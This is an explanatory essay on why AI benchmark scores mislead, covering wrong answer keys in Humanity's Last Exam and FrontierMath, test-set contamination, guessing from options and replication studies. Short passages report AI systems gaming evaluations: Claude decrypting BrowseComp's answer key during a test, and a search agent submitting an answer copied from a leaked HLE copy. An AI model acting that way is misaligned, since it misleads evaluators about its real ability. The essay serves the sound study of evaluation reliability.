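HLE's contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got past the models. Suppose that 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, were flawed and that all of these defeated the models. The other 9,500 that passed were then sound, and the flawed share before any human review was

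3,500 / 13,000 ≈ 27%.

In this example every flawed question passes the filter, but only 14% of sound ones do (9,500 of 66,500). Stronger filtering models would increase the share of flawed questions in the final set. If they had solved 95% of the sound questions, only 3,325 of those would have passed, and just over half of the questions kept would have been flawed. This would also explain some of the pattern in human agreement that Phang and colleagues observed.

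The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody measured the error rate among the submissions. It is not obviously too high, as up to about a quarter of the questions that GPQA's makers first collected may have been flawed.
- Flawed items do not always defeat models. If a model had matched the official answer on a fifth of them, 2,800 would have passed, or about 22% of the 13,000.
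- The 70,000 attempts include revisions, and the calculation treats each as a separate question. A contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail may introduce an error along the way, so revision could push the share up.

Human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, and HLE's makers later estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set. If 27% of the questions were flawed before this review, a flawed question would have been about half as likely as a sound one to survive review and correction. That would be a modest improvement, as one might expect when reviewers were not required to check each solution in full.

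### The noise ceiling

A score on a set with flawed items is a mixture:

S = (1 − φ) · a + φ · b,

where φ is the flawed share, a is the model's accuracy on sound items and b is how often it matches the official answer on flawed ones. A perfect solver has a = 1, so the noise ceiling, the highest score it could expect, is

C = 1 − φ + φ · b*,

where b* is the rate at which the perfect solver's answers match the official ones on flawed items. If it never matches them, C is simply 1 − φ. For HLE, treating the 15.4% of disputed answers as flawed gives a ceiling of 84.6%.

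One of GPQA's makers has argued that a flawed benchmark remains useful if it has an estimated ceiling of this kind. Experts agreed with about 74% of the official answers in GPQA's original pool. On this view, a rise in a model's score up to 74% can count as a gain in scientific knowledge and reasoning, provided that models learn to answer the sound questions first. Errors in the set then reduce the usable range at the top but don't invalidate the results below it. By the same argument, the ceiling for GPQA Diamond is somewhere between 74% and 100%, probably near the upper end.

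Models can score above 1 − φ because some mistakes are predictable. The badly worded GPQA question on quantum physics also had a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still identify the official answer by checking which option met certain general conditions. GPQA's maker concludes that, above the ceiling, a rising score increasingly reflects skill at anticipating question writers' mistakes. That skill can be useful, but it isn't what GPQA is meant to measure.

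The mixture formula also shows why errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. With φ = 15.4% and b = 0, flawed items account for about 17% of the misses of a model that solves 10% of the sound questions, and about 65% of the misses of a model that solves 90% of them. In early 2025, the best scores were below 10%, so errors in the key made little difference to the conclusion that HLE was hard.

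### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, carried out the first widely discussed audit of HLE after its researchers tried an agent on it and noticed errors. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White report that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

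*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports lower figures for HLE. It puts disagreement at 15.4% across all subjects, counting only disputes that survived discussion, in which student auditors, organisers and question writers went over each apparent error until they agreed. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse, found disagreement on about 18%. That figure rose to 25% when HLE's makers counted every question to which at least one expert objected.

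Physicists found similar problems while preparing a study of how well models can check one another's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 99 text-only HLE physics questions that required an exact answer and several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped 11 questions during labelling because they were ill-posed or allowed more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles that it did not state. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

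Of the 16 questions with wrong answers, 14 stayed in the study with corrected answers, so at most two can be among the 11 that were dropped. At least 25 of the 99 questions were therefore flawed, counting ill-posed ones.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, as a check on the experts. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose between them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the reviewers could not settle whether they were valid.

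The figure of 668 understates how many of HLE's questions were sound. Many repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. Faults in a question's wording or answer can affect scores. For most of the models tested, the gain on the whole text-only set was about 26% of the gain on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions must have made up roughly 26% of the set.

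### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in subject matter. "Humanity's Last Exam" notes that experts disagree more often in health and medicine than in other fields, and FutureHouse looked only at chemistry and biology. Chance also contributes, since a sample of 200 questions gives the 15.4% figure a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

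The definition of an error matters at least as much. HLE's makers estimated an error rate of 18% or 25% for the same questions, depending on how many experts had to object, and the higher figure is near the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The physics figure is 16% if only wrong answers count and at least 25% if ill-posed questions count too.

A single objection from a reviewer can be mistaken. According to HLE's makers, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that others had missed. Some questions draw on their authors' unpublished experiments, which nobody can check against the literature. Others ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who looks for a fully documented answer may reject them unfairly. These are fair reasons not to treat 29% as the error rate. But a question's author can also persuade reviewers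 to drop a correct objection, and a model's failure on a question that only its author can verify is poor evidence about the model.

Two of the corrections by Zhai and colleagues show how much judgement is involved. In a medical question, the official answer placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, in the reticular formation. They changed it to the midbrain, which contains the relevant nerve nuclei. The original answer looks like a straightforward error. The other question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the proposals if the same model played both roles. The official answer was that it would not always accept them, because hardware computes the two roles in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer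 to always, which is right in theory. An engineer could reasonably say that the question was meant to test knowledge of the hardware difference.

A fair estimate seems to be that 15% to 30% of HLE questions are scored unreliably. The lower figure counts disputes that survived discussion, and the higher figures include ambiguous questions or single objections. If models never match a faulty answer, the highest scores they could get are 85% and 70%, respectively.

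### What changes after repair

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and the corrected text-only questions, averaging five attempts per question. They put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 in their results. The table shows five of the seven models in their main results. Its last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that the corrected questions make up 26% of the set.

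| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

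Before correction, the models still matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of these questions, so the assumption that models always fail flawed questions is only approximately right. Some of the matches may come from questions with incorrect wording but a correct official answer.

After the errors were corrected, every model did better on these questions than on the rest, and the weaker models did much better. This would be expected if the filter had kept these questions because of their errors. A question without errors had to be hard to pass the filter, but an easy question with a wrong answer passed automatically because models that answered it correctly were marked wrong. Once the answer is corrected, models do well on it.

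A less flattering explanation is that the corrected answers may lean towards what models tend to say, because models contributed to the repairs. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but experts who see a model's answer may find it persuasive. The "other questions" also include the uncertain ones, some of which are probably flawed and would lower the figures in that column. The available results do not distinguish between these explanations.

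The corrections changed the models' scores much more than their order. All seven models kept their places, except that the corrections broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The original set ranked these models fairly well on HLE's questions, but it gave a poor estimate of how far each model was from answering all of them.

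Wrong answers in the answer key also distorted measurements of the models' calibration, which HLE assesses by comparing their stated confidence with their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the corrected questions. Some of the apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in answers that the key had wrongly rejected.

HLE-Verified also has a noise ceiling. Its 689 uncertain questions make up 28% of the set, so the ceiling is between about 72% (if all of them are faulty and models never match their answers) and 100% (if all are sound).

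### Errors without a filter, and a smaller HLE

FrontierMath shows that a question set can contain many wrong answers even without model-based filtering. Its problems were not filtered this way, yet Epoch AI's 2026 review found fatal errors in about a third of them. Because a wrong guess almost never matches a FrontierMath answer, the highest achievable score on the original set was probably close to 67%, rather than the 93% implied by Epoch AI's first estimate that 7% of problems were faulty. Scores from before and after the June 2026 corrections are not directly comparable.

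The gap between the two estimates suggests that a noise ceiling estimated when a benchmark is new may be much too high. A problem that takes a specialist several hours to solve takes about as long to check, so early reviewers are likely to miss errors. Strong models help find these errors, because more of their disagreements with the answer key point to real mistakes in it.

HLE's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, half are reasoning questions and half are knowledge questions, all with open answers. Without answer options, a model is much less likely to guess correctly.

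Selecting the best questions from a flawed set can remove errors without rewriting any questions, but it can also change the difficulty. If the selectors treat a model's agreement with the official answer as a sign that a question is sound, they will favour questions that models can already solve, reversing the bias of the original filter. Removing flawed items raises scores even when the selection is neutral, as the mixture formula implies. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on the original HLE is therefore not evidence that a model has improved.

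## Can a model score well by having seen or guessed the answers?

A public question set can become less useful after its release because people copy the questions to other websites, quote them in papers and argue about the answers, and developers then train new models on text from the web. If the questions are multiple-choice, a model can also sometimes pick the right option without solving the problem.

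Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share a of the rest. Its score is

S = c + (1 − c) · a.

If 20% of the questions have leaked (c = 20%), a model that can solve 30% of such questions gains 14 points and scores 44%, while one that can solve 90% gains 2 points and scores 92%. Contamination can therefore also hide differences between models.

### Copies in the training data

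Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* that a small model can outscore leading models on a test by memorising it. They trained models of 23 to 220 million parameters directly on the test questions of HELM-lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. A 69-million-parameter model trained on nine of the tests beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine, as of May 2025. On GSM8K, for example, it scored 98.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95.6%. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, it scored 0%, while Claude scored 97.2%. Random guessing gives about 25% on OpenBookQA, so the small model had not learned to choose one of the options.

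This was a deliberate worst case. A more realistic leak would be some copies of a test mixed into a huge collection of other text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test (5,000 competition problems) into the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them. Models this small cannot solve competition problems, so their high scores came entirely from memory. In a capable model, memory adds to real ability, which makes the two harder to separate.

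Contamination does not always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels of between 1% and 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Contamination was associated with clearly higher accuracy on two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but made little difference on MMLU. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), larger Llama models generally gained more from contamination than smaller ones.

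Some current models can reproduce test questions with their answers, which is direct evidence that they have seen them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models (models that have only been through pretraining) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue generating text after the answer. Some produced other questions from the same test. The study counted a question as leaked only if the output contained its full text, all its options and the right answer. By this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set and 80.1% of GSM8K. The other three models reproduced no GPQA questions and at most 5.1% of GSM8K.

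Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, although it solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, compared with 92% of those it had. That six-point gap is much smaller than the 74-point fall in its score, but it could understate the effect of the leak, because some of the questions ERNIE did not recite may also have been in its training data.

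### Tests for memorised questions

Developers can search their own training data for copies of the questions. Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, often by supplying the first part of a question and checking whether the model completes it word for word. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this method gives false alarms. With 80% of the text supplied, seven models between them exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from a mathematics competition held after all seven models had been released. Competition problems often end with a stock phrase such as "Find m+n", which a model can complete without having seen the problem. There were no false alarms when 60% of the text or less was supplied.

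The method can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test, when given the first 60% of each one. DeepSeek trained that model further to make one of its own, which showed almost no such recall. Anand points out that the new model may have kept the benefit of the contamination while losing the ability to recite the problems, although the experiment doesn't prove this. A model's failure to complete the questions is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen them.

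Another test hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to restore it. Success suggests that the model has seen the question, since knowing chemistry would not be enough to work out how an examiner worded a wrong answer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all restored hidden options much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so the success rate on established benchmarks does not directly measure contamination.

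### Paraphrases and near-duplicates

An article that disputes an answer in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) may paraphrase the question. A model trained on the article can learn the answer, but a filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss the article. Other texts contain the same problem as a test question by coincidence. For instance, one task in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written one.

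In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such near-duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They counted a text as a near-duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

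They then trained Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and rose equally on the half whose near-duplicates the model had not seen. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed the near-duplicates into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Accuracy on the unseen half was then 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the near-duplicates.

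This is real learning, since the model improved on questions that were absent from its training data in any form, but it undermines the claim that the questions lie outside the training distribution. The effect on other tests varied. After training on MuSR near-duplicates, the model did no better on a related set of detective stories, but it scored close to chance on them from the start, so that result is weak evidence against transfer. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. On a set of logic puzzles, near-duplicates barely helped or lowered accuracy.

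### Choices guided by the score

A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its questions. Developers try many mixtures of data and training methods, and if they keep the version that scores best, they select partly for luck. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and their answers are independent. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 57% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and about 52% on the 2,500 questions of HLE. Real versions of one model share many answers, so the effect would usually be smaller.

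Deliberate tuning can raise scores further. Qin and colleagues use "benchmaxxing" for practices such as writing training questions that resemble a benchmark's, or adapting a model to its answer format. Recitation tests and searches for copied questions don't detect these practices. A better check is whether the model also improves on a control benchmark from the same field. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the control score alongside the main one. New equivalents of the original questions can expose a model fitted to those particular questions, but not one fitted only to their style.

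### Finding the answers during the test

Models that can search the web may find the answers while they take the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) named this search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, they tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA attempts. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead.

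Models might score higher on questions where they retrieve a copy simply because those questions are easier. To test this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. These questions make up 3.4% of HLE, so the effect on the overall score is about half a point. That could change the order of two close models but not the overall level of the scores. This estimate is a minimum because the check did not cover copies on other sites.

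The overall benefit of search was much larger. Search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research. It made hardly any difference on GPQA. When Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, the agents still scored well above their results without search on HLE and SimpleQA. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from material that anyone could have used to research the questions. A score with search measures both finding information and reasoning, and Chen (2026) notes that it can change as web pages are added or removed.

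Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the pages that agents retrieved, using text matching to find the question and a language model to judge whether the answer was there too. The agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam set that many websites reproduce. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set.

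Wang and colleagues also report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on a subset of 149 HLE questions. This figure seems less secure. It matches the gap between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which its searches turned up no suspicious web addresses (20.8%), but the two sets may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could account for two points at most. On MedMCQA, by contrast, accuracy was higher on the questions without suspicious addresses. A better way to measure the effect is to block a source and repeat the same questions, as Han and colleagues did.

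### Guessing from the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer from the options without seeing the questions.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
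| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Options written by language models seem to make answers easier to guess without the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, which should have made guessing harder, yet a model shown only the options did slightly better on MMLU-Pro. GPQA took explicit steps against such shortcuts, but SuperGPQA, a larger set that others built with help from language models, has them. These results show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them when it can also read the question.

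To remove the clues, Chandak and colleagues gave models only the question and had a second model check whether the written response matched the official answer. They call this answer matching. On 126 GPQA Diamond questions that two people judged to have a single clear answer without the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models. The best model they tested scored 60%, and several models changed rank.

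Clues in the options may not explain the whole drop. A model that can write the correct answer to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70% on the multiple-choice version. Options also let a model check its work, and Chandak and colleagues saw models try again when their first result was not on the list. Using the options this way takes some knowledge of the subject, but it is easier than answering without them. High scores on GPQA may therefore overstate how well a model answers when a user offers no options. This problem does not affect FrontierMath, and it affects at most the 24% of HLE questions that are multiple-choice.

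### Markers, access rules and private sets

Many benchmark makers add a canary string to their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude those files from training. This works only if developers do the search and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which other users had removed the string. Both benchmarks also had access controls on Hugging Face, but people with access had posted open copies. Encryption has also failed to protect answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude recognised the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and decrypted its answers during the test.

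A private set is a stronger defence because there is nothing public to copy. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions can also expose memorised answers, but it can miss training on similar questions, which may raise both scores. In the MuSR experiment with near-duplicates, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the test, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the training even if one of them had been private.

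Testing a commercial model on a private question set usually means sending the questions to the model developer's servers. The developer could in principle keep them, even if it never receives the answers.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI disclosed the funding on the day OpenAI reported the o3 result. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was involved, and an Epoch AI contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

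Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. These included 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising and that would be held back for independent tests. OpenAI would receive the wording of those 50 but not their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the lack of openness.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its verbal agreement not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but outsiders had no way to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported result was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-back problems. A ban on training also leaves other uses open, such as choosing between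 versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores or writing practice problems in the same style.

The 50 held-back problems could reveal only a large effect. If a model's true success rate were about 25% on both these and the 250 open problems, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the two sets. A leak that raised the score on the open problems by 10 points might therefore go unnoticed.

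### More weight on private tests

Some evaluators have since moved further towards private questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to game the results. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, because the best models now score too close to full marks for it to distinguish them. The private material includes AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks the company built, and the solutions to CritPt, a benchmark whose problems are not private.

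The company that owns AA-Briefcase does not develop the models it ranks, which avoids the main difficulty with FrontierMath. The change should make memorised answers count for less in the index, but it offers little protection against training on similar office tasks, which could also raise scores on the private test. Private benchmarks have also reached their ceilings about as fast as public ones, which suggests leaked answers are not the main reason scores rise.

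## What happens when the questions are replaced or altered?

Researchers can check a score on a fixed set by writing new questions using the same procedure (replication) or by changing the old questions in ways that should not matter (perturbation). They then retest the same models and compare the scores.

Replication tests whether a score holds on new questions from the same population. If the score falls, either the models had become fitted to the old questions or the new ones are harder. Perturbation keeps the question but changes features such as names or numbers. If the two versions are equally hard, a fall suggests that the model relied on details that have no bearing on the answer. But an altered question stays close to the original, so a steady score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other questions in the subject.

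### New photographs for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr that people had uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick the ones that showed the right object. On the resulting 10,000 images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which was about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the new scores well:

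new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that led another by 10 points on the old images led by about 11 on the new ones. Later models also lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most chances to do so. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, although they could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

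They also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can shift. From the same pool, they built three test sets of correctly labelled photographs, which differed in the share of workers who had picked each image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third.

The 11.8-point fall came from the set that Recht and colleagues had matched to the original by the share of workers who said each photograph fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had made the new set harder. They compare it to matching fair coins to two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and be mistaken for matches. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so some unclear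 photographs got high marks by luck. The Flickr pool held more unclear photographs than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of them, so more ended up in the new set.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the workers picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. In the earlier data, workers had picked the new images slightly more often. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the fall unexplained.

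Models can score lower on a rebuilt hard question set even if they memorised nothing in the original. Suppose someone wrote new questions for GPQA and kept those that both experts answered correctly. If the new pool contained more bad questions than GPQA's did, more bad questions would pass by luck, and models' scores would fall.

### A second school mathematics test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K problems of the required difficulty. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

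The team checked in several ways that the new GSM1k problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. People asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two old models, trained on data from before GSM8K's release, also did about equally well on both tests, although such weak models solve few problems of either kind.

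Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every model size. With about 1,200 problems in each test and accuracy near 90%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.4 points. Since people found the new problems about as easy as the old ones, overfitting is a much better explanation here than it was for ImageNet. But the leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower on the new problems, solved more than half of them.

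Memorised problems explain only part of the overfitting. The models that assigned the highest probabilities to GSM8K's text, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. One of the most overfitted models did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but hardly any gap.

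The leading models may have done well because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or because they could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data only for its largest model.

### What new questions can miss

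More recently, researchers have deliberately trained models on a benchmark to see whether new questions would reveal the training. *JudgeAgent* (2025) trained several models on existing tests, then tested them on the original questions and on extended ones generated by a language model. Scores rose on the original questions, but almost none of this gain carried over to the extended ones, and on the medical test MedQA, scores on the extended questions fell.

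They do not always do so, as the MuSR experiment with near-duplicates showed. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-8B, for ten passes over data containing either exact copies or near-duplicates of half the MuSR questions. The other half can be used in place of a replication, since it was made the same way and the model had not trained on it.

| Training data | Accuracy on the leaked half | Accuracy on the other half |
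|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary data only | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary data with near-duplicates | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary data with exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% |

A replication would easily expose the exact copies, because they produced a gap of 34 points. With near-duplicates, the gap was 5 points, about the same as before any training. Both kinds of leak also led to higher accuracy on the other half than ordinary data did.

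New questions can also resemble training data by accident. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on regularly updated text, warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test set.

### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known perturbation study, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions and tended to be lower than on the original problems. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, scores fell by as much as 65%. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

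Each result has other possible explanations. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems will usually score between about 84% and 96%, so some variation between fillings is unavoidable. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled with larger numbers in otherwise identical problems, so they matched the size of the answers in GSM1k. The fall in scores after a clause is added is the strongest evidence, because it is too large to be explained by luck. But the added clause also makes the model decide whether the writer meant the extra detail to count, which the original problem did not require.

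Later studies have mostly altered difficult problems, such as competition mathematics. One early example, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance* (2024), rewrote problems as small programs that produce new numbers for every test. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results suggested substantial contamination of the MATH test, even for leading models. They also note that the method's main weakness is that new numbers cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

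Hard problems are also more difficult to alter fairly. Changing only the numbers can make a problem take many more steps, as in questions about greatest common factors. In a competition problem, a new number may require a different method. To interpret a fall in score, we need to know how people or a reliable solver would do on both versions.

### Questions from a generator

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) replaces the list of questions with programs that write new ones for each test. Its 44 tasks range from adding up numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. There are so many possible questions that a model is very unlikely to have seen that exact one before, and solver programs work out every valid answer in advance. Looking up the answers doesn't help much either. Web search raised GPT-5's scores on three public mathematics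 tests by 16 to 17 points, but its score on BeyondBench's hard tasks by less than 2.

Models that score over 90% on GSM8K reach only about 50% on BeyondBench. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that older tests overstate reasoning ability. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because BeyondBench includes Sudoku, which is not a new version of GSM8K's school word problems. The gap may only mean that BeyondBench's tasks are harder.

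Making a puzzle larger can also test whether the answer fits within a model's length limit, rather than how well the model reasons. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens (word pieces) per move, eight disks need 3,060 tokens, while 20 disks need over 12 million. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2025 dispute that was partly about this problem. Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapsed on altered versions of familiar tasks, and Opus and Lawsen replied that many of the apparent failures came from length limits or ambiguous instructions. BeyondBench leaves out questions whose answers would be too long for the model.

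To find out whether developers could game the benchmark, Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 66,000 generated questions and tested it on different questions from the same programs. They compared the result with that of training on the test questions from two fixed sets.

| Benchmark | What the model trained on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | The test questions themselves | 83.2% | 99.1% |
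| MATH | The test questions themselves | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| BeyondBench | Other questions from the same programs | 36.1% | 57.4% |

They conclude that training can almost solve a fixed set, while BeyondBench remains challenging. The comparison is uneven because only the models in the first two rows saw the questions they were tested on. A fairer test would train a model on other competition problems and then give it MATH. The table does show that a generator prevents a model from reciting answers, but not from improving by training on similar questions, which raised the BeyondBench score by 21 points. After that training, the new questions were also in-distribution by definition, since the same programs had produced the training data.

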